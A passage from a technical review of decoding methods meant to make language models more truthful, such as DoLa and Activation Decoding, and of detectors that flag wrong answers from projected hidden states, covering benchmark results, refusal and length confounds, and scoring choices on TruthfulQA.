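The 12-point fall in true and informative answers for the 70B model is unreliable because of how the answers were judged. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 53.1% of the questions, but only 22.3% of its answers were rated uninformative. At least 30% of all its answers must therefore have been refusals that the judge rated as informative. With Activation Decoding, refusals fell by four points while uninformative answers rose by more than ten, so the judge may have rated similar refusals differently under the two methods.

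The multiple-choice and short-answer results, which don't depend on that judge, are also negative. MC1 fell by 8.2 and 7.3 points, much more than in any of the original tests. Exact match fell in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but by less than a point in four of those five. The method also gave no consistent benefit on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several reasoning steps. When the models answered from memory without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 7.4% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 11.8% to 11.4% for the larger one.

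Both re-tests used Activation Decoding as a baseline for the team's own method, so neither team had much reason to look for its best settings. A layer and strength that suit Llama-2 might not suit Llama-3, which has a vocabulary four times as large. Still, the gains in the original paper grew with model size, which suggested that stronger models would benefit more, and the Llama-3 results do not support that prediction.

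Some later results under the same name don't test the original rule. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) includes a baseline called ActDec for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The baseline computes an entropy from the middle third of the layers and halves the sampling temperature whenever that entropy falls below a threshold. This changes how often sampling picks the top token, but not which token ranks first. Activation Decoding gives each candidate its own correction so that a different token can rank first.

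The choice of judge can determine whether a method appears to help or harm, which matters for reading the TruthfulQA gains. The more recent *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) examined how judges and refusals affect comparisons of this type, though it did not include Activation Decoding. Three AI judges rated 61.1%, 50.6% and 39.4% of the same greedy answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both true and informative. When the model was asked to criticise and revise its answers, its score rose 3.1 points under the original judge but fell 3.9 under GPT-6 Astra.

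Sun also checked directly whether a gain came from refusals. A small trained component that adjusts the model's logits scored 0.5 points above greedy decoding on 200 questions. After Sun removed the 15 questions on which greedy decoding had produced "I have no comment", the component scored 2.7 points below greedy decoding. Both differences were within the margin of error. The same check on Activation Decoding would be a better test than the estimate from its published totals, because it would compare Activation Decoding with greedy decoding only on questions that greedy decoding had answered.

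For the comparisons that covered all 817 questions, Sun's 95% confidence intervals extended about 2.5 to 3 points either side of the measured difference. Chen and colleagues report no intervals. If theirs were similar, the 3.3-point gain for the 7B model would be barely distinguishable from zero, while the 8.6-point gain for the 70B model would be clearly distinguishable. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of judge.

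## Detecting wrong answers from projected states

A detector estimates whether an answer is wrong without changing it. Contextual entropy, which measures how evenly the prompt's tokens activate a candidate answer, can serve as a detector, but most later scores use the hidden states at or after the answer. Classifiers trained on projected states reach the highest AUROCs, above 0.9. A recent score that needs no labelled answers reaches about 0.7, a few points higher than the AUROC obtained from the entropy of the model's ordinary output.

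### Entropy at every layer

A model that is unsure of the next word usually spreads its probability over many tokens. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this spread at every layer. They applied the logit lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, and computed the entropy of each resulting distribution. This gives 96 entropies for Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers. A small neural network, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, combines them into one score.

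TriLens fits a classifier, so it isn't training-free and falls under T2 in Huang's grading. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four question-answering datasets. The table compares TriLens with other scores for Llama-3 8B.

| Llama-3 8B | Labels | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens classifier | For training | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
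| Probe on hidden states | For training | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Residual-stream entropy, best layer | To choose the layer | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average output entropy | None | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| LLM-Check | None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, on average, under the model, and LLM-Check is a 2024 method that scores the structure of the model's attention. Across all three models, the training-free scores had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.75. TriLens had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, where a hidden-state probe reached 0.83 and TriLens 0.81.

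The size of this advantage is somewhat uncertain. The main results average 0.91, but the paper's control tests average 0.87 with the same inputs and type of classifier, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The attention and feed-forward entropies seem to add information. A classifier using only the residual stream averaged 0.87 in the main tests, compared with 0.91 for one using all three. This is slightly surprising, because normalising each component separately discards its size.

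Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on how much each layer's distribution differs from the final layer's, the quantity used in layer contrast. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 on Llama-3 8B. Adding these differences to the entropies changed the average AUROC by less than 0.001, so the two measurements seem to carry largely the same information.

### What a single layer shows

The residual-stream entropy at one layer is the part of TriLens closest to a training-free score. At the best layer, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. But Yang and colleagues found that layer by comparing results from every layer, which a user without labelled answers couldn't do. The best layer also varied widely, from the second layer to the last.

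On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best layer for both Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 was the last one, where the logit lens gives the model's ordinary output, so those results don't use intermediate states. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, this final-layer entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, while the average output entropy in the table had 0.59. Both scores come from the same layer, so the gap is presumably due to which tokens each one covers, and that choice may matter more here than the choice of layer.

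Combining layers helped much more on some datasets than on others. A classifier trained on the residual-stream entropies from every layer beat the best single layer by 0.14 to 0.21 on HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that these datasets define a wrong answer differently.

### Supplied errors and the model's own errors

Yang and colleagues used the labels that come with HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0. HaluEval includes hallucinated answers that someone else's system generated in advance. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about passages, including some that the passages don't answer, so its labels concern faithfulness to a text more than factuality. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues mention only a fixed preprocessing procedure, so it is unclear where the wrong answers came from.

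The researchers then ran each complete sequence through the model in a single pass, without having it generate any text. Suppose a dataset gives "Spokane" as the capital of Washington state, but the model would have answered "Olympia". Its hidden states may show a conflict between the supplied text and its own prediction. That conflict would be weaker or absent if the model had generated "Seattle" because it assigned that answer the highest probability.

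Yang and colleagues' own explanation relies on such a conflict. They suggest that entropy can rise when feed-forward layers recall the true token while the "forced context fixes the output on the wrong one". A detector that works for this reason might do much worse on errors the model makes on its own.

Perplexity barely separated right from wrong answers on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.59, so the supplied answers aren't simply improbable text. Right and wrong answers may still differ in style or length. For Gemma-2 9B, the best single layers on HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 were the second and third of 42, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 respectively. The model is unlikely to have retrieved and compared facts by that point, so those early differences probably reflect the wording.

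### How far a feed-forward layer shifts the prediction

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a projected distribution changes across a feed-forward layer, rather than how spread out the distribution is. It comes from ReDeEP, a 2025 method for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. Feed-forward layers supply much of a model's parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in its weights, so a large change might show that the model is using that knowledge.

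Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested the score as a detector. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after each feed-forward update. If the two distributions are $q$ and $r$, the score for that layer is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$P_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{m_v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v r_v \log\frac{r_v}{m_v}, \qquad m_v = \frac{q_v+r_v}{2}$$

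The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when they have no tokens in common. In the earlier worked example, where a feed-forward update raises "Olympia" from 26% to 62% and lowers "Seattle" from 72% to 38%, the score is about 0.07. The reverse update would have the same score, because swapping $q$ and $r$ doesn't change the formula. The score therefore doesn't indicate whether the layer moved the model towards the truth.

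Liu and colleagues had six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answer TriviaQA questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. For each model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the scores from all layers. These classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77. On MMLU, where the model picks a letter from a list, the AUROCs for the five models tested were only 0.54 to 0.56.

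These results don't show that a high score by itself indicates a correct answer, because a random forest can learn any relation between the scores and the labels. Liu and colleagues expected high scores to indicate correct answers because greater use of stored knowledge should go with greater confidence. Elsewhere in the paper, they subtract the parametric knowledge score when estimating how much a supplied document helps. The score can therefore count for or against an answer depending on the task, and a training-free rule would have to specify which in advance.

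### The depth at which an answer emerges

Another possible sign of an error is how late the answer first ranks highly. If "Olympia" ranks 900th, 40th, third and first at four successive layers, it emerges at the third of these layers when the threshold is the top five, and at the fourth when it is first place.

Liu and colleagues included this information in a broader set of logit-lens measurements. For every layer and position, they recorded the entropy, the generated token's rank and its negative log-probability. They also recorded whether the token belonged to the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to 50%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The token's emergence depth is the first layer where it belongs to such a group.

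A random forest trained on all these measurements reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. It is unclear how much emergence depth contributed, because Liu and colleagues didn't test it alone. On TriviaQA, the most important inputs were the entropy and the generated token's negative log-probability at the last layer, neither of which requires projecting earlier states. Classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those using only the last layer, but they also had many more inputs.

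A rule without labels would have to define "late", and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the logit lens and the tuned lens would need different thresholds. Cross-layer entropy, which measures how evenly a candidate's probability is spread over a range of layers, needs no threshold.

### Comparing states with words for doubt

The entropy of a projected state doesn't depend on which tokens have the probability. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, instead measure whether a state points towards words that express doubt. They build the measure in four steps:

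1. Take 61 published words for uncertainty, such as "unclear" and "dubious", and 348 for certainty, such as "doubtless" and "conclusive". Sort both lists into four categories (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty) and drop any word that needs more than one token.
2. Use the J-lens to find a direction in the hidden state for each word.
3. In each category, average the directions for the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words. This removes much of what the two groups share.
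4. Make the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another and give them unit length.

The second step uses the J-lens in reverse. It starts from a word $a$ and finds the direction in the hidden state that raises the word's score fastest:

$$g_{l,a} = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,J_l\big)^{\top} e_a$$

Here $\gamma$ contains the learned constants of the final normalisation, and $e_a$ selects the row for word $a$. The method requires no labelled answers. Braun and colleagues estimated $J_l$ for one model from 100 passages of ordinary text and used published matrices for the other two. That makes the method T1 in Huang's grading.

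The categories correspond at least partly to distinctions inside a model. For each category, Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of nearly identical prompts, with a problem in only one prompt of each pair. In one pair, two vans have different capacities, and a later sentence says either "It was loaded" or "The morning van was loaded". When they averaged the hidden-state differences across the ambiguity pairs and projected the result, "ambiguous" ranked second out of 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.5, although none of the prompts contained that word or words like it.

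### From four directions to one score

Braun and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They read the hidden state at the marker that ends the reasoning, two-thirds of the way through the layers, and measured its component along each of the four directions. If $\hat\alpha_c$ are these four components, rescaled so that together they form a vector of length 1, the alignment score is

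$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\log^2\!\big(1+e^{2\hat\alpha_c}\big)}$$

A state scores 2.63 if it points equally towards all four categories of uncertainty, 2.44 if it points towards only one, and 0.63 if it points equally away from all four. The logarithm keeps every term positive, so strong certainty in one category can't cancel uncertainty in another.

The rescaling also removes information about magnitude. A state with a tiny component along every direction gets the same score as one with large components in the same proportions, so the score measures which way the state leans between doubt and certainty, but not how strongly.

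The final uncertainty score multiplies $A$ by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions during its reasoning, so output entropy is part of the method as well as the main alternative to it. If the average entropy is 0.5, the alignment score can change the final score by a factor of about four, from 0.31 to 1.31.

Looking for uncertainty words among the J-lens's top-ranked tokens is simpler, but it barely worked. At the end-of-reasoning marker, at most 0.1% of responses from any model had such a word in the top 15. Even when Braun and colleagues searched the top 100, the AUROC never exceeded 0.55 after they controlled for length. Useful information can rank far below the top tokens, as the correct answers did in Geva and colleagues' work.

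### Results after controlling for length

Response length can make an uncertainty score look better than it is. In Braun and colleagues' tests, the median wrong response was between 1.3 and 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Using the number of generated tokens as the score gave an average AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.711 for the combined score and 0.673 for average output entropy.

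To control for this, the researchers sorted responses into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table gives these figures for three models, averaged over four benchmarks with 1,000 questions each.

| Length-controlled AUROC | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Average output entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
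| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Alignment score alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Alignment score times output entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The combined score beat output entropy by 0.023, 0.021 and 0.057 AUROC. These modest but consistent gains show that the alignment score contains information that output entropy lacks. The alignment score alone was clearly better than output entropy only for Magistral. Without the length control, multiplying the alignment score by entropy lowered Magistral's AUROC from 0.685 to 0.657.

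The score detects more than expressions of doubt in the text. Counting the listed uncertainty words gave length-controlled AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59. In the 77% of Gemma's responses whose reasoning contained none of these words, the combined score still reached an AUROC of 0.686.

These averages are weak evidence about factual recall in particular, because only one of the four benchmarks, TriviaQA, consists of short factual questions. Another tests olympiad mathematics, and the other two test academic and professional subjects, often requiring several steps of reasoning.

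Braun and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly. They gave Gemma 24 easy questions and inserted counting sequences of up to 20,000 tokens before a fixed answer. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose, while averages such as output entropy fell because counting is easy to predict. The alignment score changed modestly and then levelled off. The combined score includes average entropy, so this padding would probably lower it too.

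### Adding uncertainty to the hidden states

To test whether the four directions affect behaviour, Braun and colleagues added them one at a time to Qwen3.5's hidden states, either for the prompt or for a 50-token stretch of the model's reasoning. The model's output then became hesitant or less confident, even on simple questions.

This supports the claim that the directions do more than correlate with uncertainty. But Braun and colleagues present selected examples from one model, so how often the effect occurs is unknown. The changes were also larger than they first appear, because at a typical strength they added a vector 4–9% as long as the state at each of 23 layers, and changes to the residual stream can accumulate.

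The experiment also doesn't show that the directions track correctness. A model can become less certain about an easy question without losing the information needed to answer it. A stronger test would change the directions by amounts that occur naturally and measure whether the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Output entropy is a strong baseline

Scores computed from a model's internals don't reliably beat the entropy of its output. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) compared several training-free scores on five models and five datasets. The paper's method, HeadEntropy, measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention. The table gives average AUROCs.

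| | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 |
| HeadEntropy | 0.536 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 |
| LLM-Check | 0.501 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| Average hidden state | 0.517 | 0.730 | 0.346 | 0.750 | 0.671 |
| Residual-stream updates (ICR) | 0.522 | 0.773 | 0.271 | 0.421 | 0.465 |

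On Llama-3.1 8B, only output entropy worked among these scores, and the internal scores were close to guessing. On the Qwen3 models, HeadEntropy was far better than output entropy. The comparison doesn't directly test the logit lens or the J-lens, because none of the internal scores in the table projects a state onto the vocabulary. It shows that a result from one model family may not carry over to another.

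Length may explain part of the reversal. Llama-3.1 was the only one of the five models that answered without writing out its reasoning first. HeadEntropy uses one minus the sum of the squared attention weights, which tends to rise with the number of tokens. When attention is spread evenly, this value is 0.90 for 10 tokens and 0.999 for 1,000. If wrong answers follow longer reasoning, as in Braun and colleagues' tests, HeadEntropy could partly be detecting length. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the weak Llama result as an open question and report no scores that control for length.

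The last two rows also show that the ICR score, which measures how each layer updates the residual stream, contains information about errors in both Gemma 4 and Qwen3 1.7B, but with opposite signs. An AUROC of 0.271 means that the score usually ranks answers in the wrong order, so reversing it would give 0.729. A user would need some labelled answers to know which sign to use.

### Trained probes and new kinds of question

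A trained probe is usually the better detector if labelled answers to similar questions are available. Braun and colleagues fitted several probes on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and used 256 more to choose the probes' settings. They tested the probes on new questions from the same benchmark and on the other three benchmarks.

| Length-controlled AUROC | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small 1.1 |
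|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, same benchmark | 0.771 | 0.756 | 0.720 |
| Linear probe, other benchmarks | 0.591 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
| Mean-difference probe, other benchmarks | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.624 |
| U-Space combined score | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The linear probe beat the combined score by 0.04 to 0.09 on the benchmark it was trained on but trailed it by 0.05 to 0.09 on the others. The mean-difference probe, which uses the direction from the average correct state to the average wrong one, transferred better than the linear probe for Gemma and Qwen3.5 but still did worse than the combined score.

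Larger training sets may reduce this loss. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of labelled answers per benchmark for training, and more than 30,000 for TriviaQA. A probe on layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on most benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. But three of the four benchmarks consisted of short factual questions, and transfer between those is easier than transfer between trivia and olympiad mathematics.

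### What projection leaves out

Hidden states may also contain evidence of errors that a projection score misses. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of Qwen2.5 7B. On WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions, the probes' AUROC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined. The peak came near layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2 7B and near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3 4B.

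They attribute the decline to the last layers, which prepare the state for predicting a token and might discard information about confidence that the prediction doesn't need. They didn't test this directly, and the information could instead remain in a form that is harder for their small probe to use. Either way, their result is about how the model changes its states, not what the logit lens removes when it projects a state.

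Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary can preserve nearly all of its information. Llama-3 8B has about 128,000 vocabulary tokens but only 4,096 entries in each hidden state, so the normalised state can be recovered from the full list of logits unless some columns of the unembedding matrix are redundant. Normalisation discards the state's length, but most of the loss comes from reducing the logits to a single number, such as an entropy or a rank.

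Entropy is the same whether a model asked for the capital of Washington State gives 97% to "Olympia" or to "Seattle", if the remaining 3% is split the same way. It therefore can't separate a confident correct answer from a confident mistake. A trained probe might distinguish them if the hidden states behind the two answers differ along some direction, because it can give that direction a large weight even if it barely affects the logits and the entropy.

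Direct comparisons leave it unclear how much this matters. Liu and colleagues' logit-lens classifiers had a higher AUROC than their hidden-state classifiers in 11 of 12 tests, but the logit-lens classifiers used every layer and position, while the hidden-state classifiers used one layer at one position. On accuracy, each type did better in six tests. In Yang and colleagues' study, the projected entropies also beat a hidden-state probe in 11 of 12 cases.

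The quality of the probe seems to matter at least as much as the type of input. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, TriLens had an AUROC of 0.81 and Yang and colleagues' hidden-state probe had 0.83. Bhatnagar and colleagues' probe reached 0.87 on the same model using only the question, and 0.94 when it also used the answer. The studies used different examples and labels, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A fair test would train equally flexible classifiers on the hidden states and on their projections, using the same layers, positions and answers.

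## Contrasting the final layer with an earlier one

Unlike the detectors described so far, layer contrast changes the model's answer. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The best-known version is DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which Chuang and colleagues introduced in September 2023. With DoLa, the first LLaMA models gave more true and informative answers. But its largest multiple-choice gains came partly from a scoring method that favours long answers, and a 2025 re-test found no multiple-choice benefit for most newer models.

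### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa repeats four steps each time the model writes a token:

1. Apply the output layer to the hidden states of several candidate layers, as the logit lens does. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, the candidates are the even-numbered layers from 16 to 30.
2. Compare each candidate layer's distribution with the final layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Select the layer with the largest divergence.
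3. Discard every token whose final-layer probability is below 10% of the top token's. This is the plausibility filter.
4. Divide each remaining token's final probability by its probability at the selected layer, take the logarithm, and apply softmax.

If $M$ is the selected layer and $L$ the last one, the score of a token $v$ that passes the filter is

$$F(v) = \log\frac{P^{(L)}(v)}{P^{(M)}(v)}, \qquad \hat P(v) = \mathrm{softmax}(F)_v$$

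Softmax exponentiates the scores, which cancels the logarithm. The new probability of a token is therefore its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington state, and only "Seattle" and "Olympia" pass the filter:

| Token | Selected layer | Final layer | Ratio | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.85 |
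| An unrelated token | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | 0 (fails the filter) |

Greedy decoding would write "Seattle", while DoLa writes "Olympia".

Among the tokens that pass the filter, only the ratio matters. If the probability of "Spokane" rose from 0.004 to 0.04, it would just pass, and its ratio of 10 would exceed the 6 for "Olympia". DoLa can therefore choose a token that is one-tenth as probable as the model's most probable token.

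### The two errors that the filter prevents

Chuang and colleagues took the plausibility filter from contrastive decoding, a 2022 method that subtracts a smaller model's log-probabilities instead of an earlier layer's. The filter prevents two kinds of error.

The first is a false positive, where an implausible token gets a high score. The unrelated token in the table has a final probability of 0.1%, but without the filter its ratio of 100 would give it a probability of 93% after contrast. Very small probabilities are unstable from layer to layer, so a hundredfold rise may be noise.

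The second is a false negative, where an obviously correct token gets a low score because its probability is already high at the earlier layer. Suppose the model has written "Olym" and gives "pia" a probability of 0.98 at the earlier layer and 0.99 at the last, a ratio of 1.01. Another token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10, so it would get a probability of 91% and "pia" would get 9%. The filter removes tokens with a final probability below 0.099, which leaves only "pia".

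### Why the earlier layer varies

The selection rule comes from a pattern that Chuang and colleagues saw in LLaMA-7B. When the model predicted names and dates, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the distributions projected from the upper layers still differed greatly from the final layer's. For function words and words copied from the question, the distributions changed little from about the middle layers onwards. Choosing the layer that differs most from the final one is meant to find a point before the model has added the relevant fact.

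They checked this pattern on about 3,250 examples from a dataset that marks the names in news text. The embedding layer, which comes before any processing, differed most from the final layer for 76% of ordinary tokens but only 36% of tokens in names. A layer in the upper half differed most for 22% of ordinary tokens and 59% of tokens in names.

This supports the idea that a model's predictions of names keep changing until the late layers, but it doesn't compare true names with false ones. "Seattle" and "Olympia" are both names, and DoLa helps only if the upper layers raise the probability of the true one by a larger factor.

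The choice of layer matters. On FACTOR, where a model has to prefer a true sentence to three altered versions, contrasting with a randomly chosen layer lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 7.8 percentage points for the three larger LLaMA models, but raised it by 1.0 and 1.7 points for the 7B model. Choosing the layer with the divergence rule raised accuracy for all four models, by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

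The table gives Chuang and colleagues' main results, first with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa. StrategyQA questions require several reasoning steps, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

| | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
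| TruthfulQA, Truth\*Info | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| TruthfulQA, refusals | 2.9 → 0.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

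The rise in Truth\*Info is the strongest evidence for DoLa. Fewer refusals explain only part of it. Dividing Truth\*Info by the share of informative answers gives the accuracy of the informative answers alone:

| | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative answers that were true | 28% → 42% | 35% → 47% | 46% → 53% | 41% → 52% |

Answering more questions without any improvement in accuracy would produce about 60% of the gain for the 33B model, 30% for the 65B model and almost none for the two smaller models. By the same estimate, answering more questions explained most of Activation Decoding's gain in the larger Llama-2 models.

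In one example, the 33B model changed its date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence from July 4, 1776 to the correct August 2. But it also replaced "I have no comment" with a false claim that red shoes make it harder to hide.

Some of the improvement could come from a penalty on repeated words. DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added this penalty during generation. The TruthfulQA prompt includes the phrase "I have no comment", so if the penalty also covers words in the prompt, it would discourage refusals even without layer contrast. Chuang and colleagues tested the penalty separately on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding.

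The open-ended result has some independent support. Wu and colleagues later tested layer contrast on LLaMA-2-7B-chat with a different judge and reported that it raised the accuracy of informative answers from 49% to 57%.

Contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the smaller model often made the larger models refuse to answer. The 33B model reached 81.5% Truth but refused 62.7% of questions, so its Truth\*Info was only 36.7%. On the 7B model, inference-time intervention, which uses labelled answers, reached 43.5% Truth\*Info, slightly above DoLa's 40.8%.

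Subtracting an early layer could also damage grammar, since early layers carry much of the information about sentence structure. To check this, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10 for grammar and coherence. Ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.0 for the three smaller models and barely changed for the largest.

DoLa also raised Truth\*Info from 26.6% to 46.0% on MPT-7B, a model outside the LLaMA family. But it lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news items from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the layers of such a small model don't hold sufficiently distinct knowledge. That might explain why DoLa didn't help, but accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so the contrast must also have damaged the model's predictions.

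### Adding up scores without normalising them

Multiple-choice tests compare whole answers, so researchers have to add up the scores of each answer's tokens. Ordinary scoring adds log-probabilities. For TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax and added the raw log ratios $F(v)$ instead. The two are related by

$$\log \hat P(v) = F(v) - \log\sum_u e^{F(u)}$$

The last term is the same for every token at a given position. Leaving it out can't change which token greedy decoding picks, so it doesn't affect the open-ended results. But a six-token answer has six of these terms and a two-token answer has two, so leaving them out does affect comparisons between answers of different lengths.

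Suppose the earlier layer spreads its probability evenly over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, and the filter is off. Every ratio is then 32,000 times the token's final probability. After normalisation, this factor cancels and the contrast leaves the final probabilities unchanged. Without normalisation, each token's score is its final log-probability plus 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,000.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
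|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 2 | 6 |
| Final probability of each token | 30% | 10% |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −2.4 | −13.8 |
| Sum of raw log ratios | 18.3 | 48.4 |

The model assigns the short answer a higher probability, but the long one has a much higher raw score, even though the earlier layer contributed no information. A token with a probability of 1% still adds 5.8 to its answer's total.

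Normalised scores also depend on answer length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the total, and ordinary scoring tends to favour short answers. But the baseline uses the same rule, so comparing it with normalised DoLa isolates the effect of the contrast.

Da Silva and colleagues showed how well scoring that favors long answers can perform without contrasting layers. They shifted the final layer's logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without softmax. The table compares the resulting MC2 scores with DoLa's for four models.

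| MC2 | Ordinary scoring | DoLa, raw scores | DoLa, normalised | No contrast, 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 40.6 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 59.7 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 63.4 | 48.8 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 62.8 | 48.2 | 64.3 |

Adding a constant reproduced nearly all of raw DoLa's gain on the first two models and exceeded it on the other two. Da Silva and colleagues say this works because the correct answer to some TruthfulQA questions is the longest.

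If the score depends mainly on which option is longest, neither the model nor the layer should matter much, and the original results fit this explanation. With DoLa, the four LLaMA models have almost the same MC2 scores, between 62.3 and 64.9, although their scores without it range from 40.6 to 49.5. Chuang and colleagues also got scores of 61.1 to 63.6 by always contrasting with the embedding layer.

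It may also explain why LLaMA-2 7B's MC2 on TruthfulQA rose from 43.4 to 61.1 when Chen and colleagues ranked the options by contextual entropy alone. Adding 20 to the same model's logits gives an MC2 of 61.8.

Other features of the options can reveal the answer. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators then released a new version. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models perform very similarly on both versions, so they don't seem to exploit the weakness much. This is less reassuring about DoLa's raw scores, where the preference for long answers comes from the scoring rule rather than the model.

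### What DoLa's developers say about the scores

In the September 2023 version of their paper, Chuang and colleagues report the 63.8 for LLaMA-7B without mentioning the missing softmax. They explain the omission in an appendix to a later version, which appeared before the re-test. They write that leaving out softmax gave better results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, so they left it out for this test only. With softmax, the 7B model's MC2 is 52.2, which they point out is still much better than 40.6.

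The re-test's corrected figure of 52.0 is almost identical, so the two teams agree on the size of the effect but not on whether the higher figure is legitimate. The appendix describes normalisation as an implementation choice, but choosing an implementation because it scores higher on the benchmark tends to inflate the reported result. Chuang and colleagues give a normalised score only for the 7B model, and the re-test didn't include the larger first-generation models, so neither paper corrects the MC2 gains for the 13B, 33B and 65B models.

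The documentation for Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* doesn't discuss the issue. It lists only the first LLaMA models as supported.

### The 2025 re-test

In July 2025, Da Silva and colleagues published their re-test of ten models, which uses normalised scores throughout. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers and then six filter thresholds. The table gives the results for the settings they selected, which on TruthfulQA were those with the highest MC1.

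| | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
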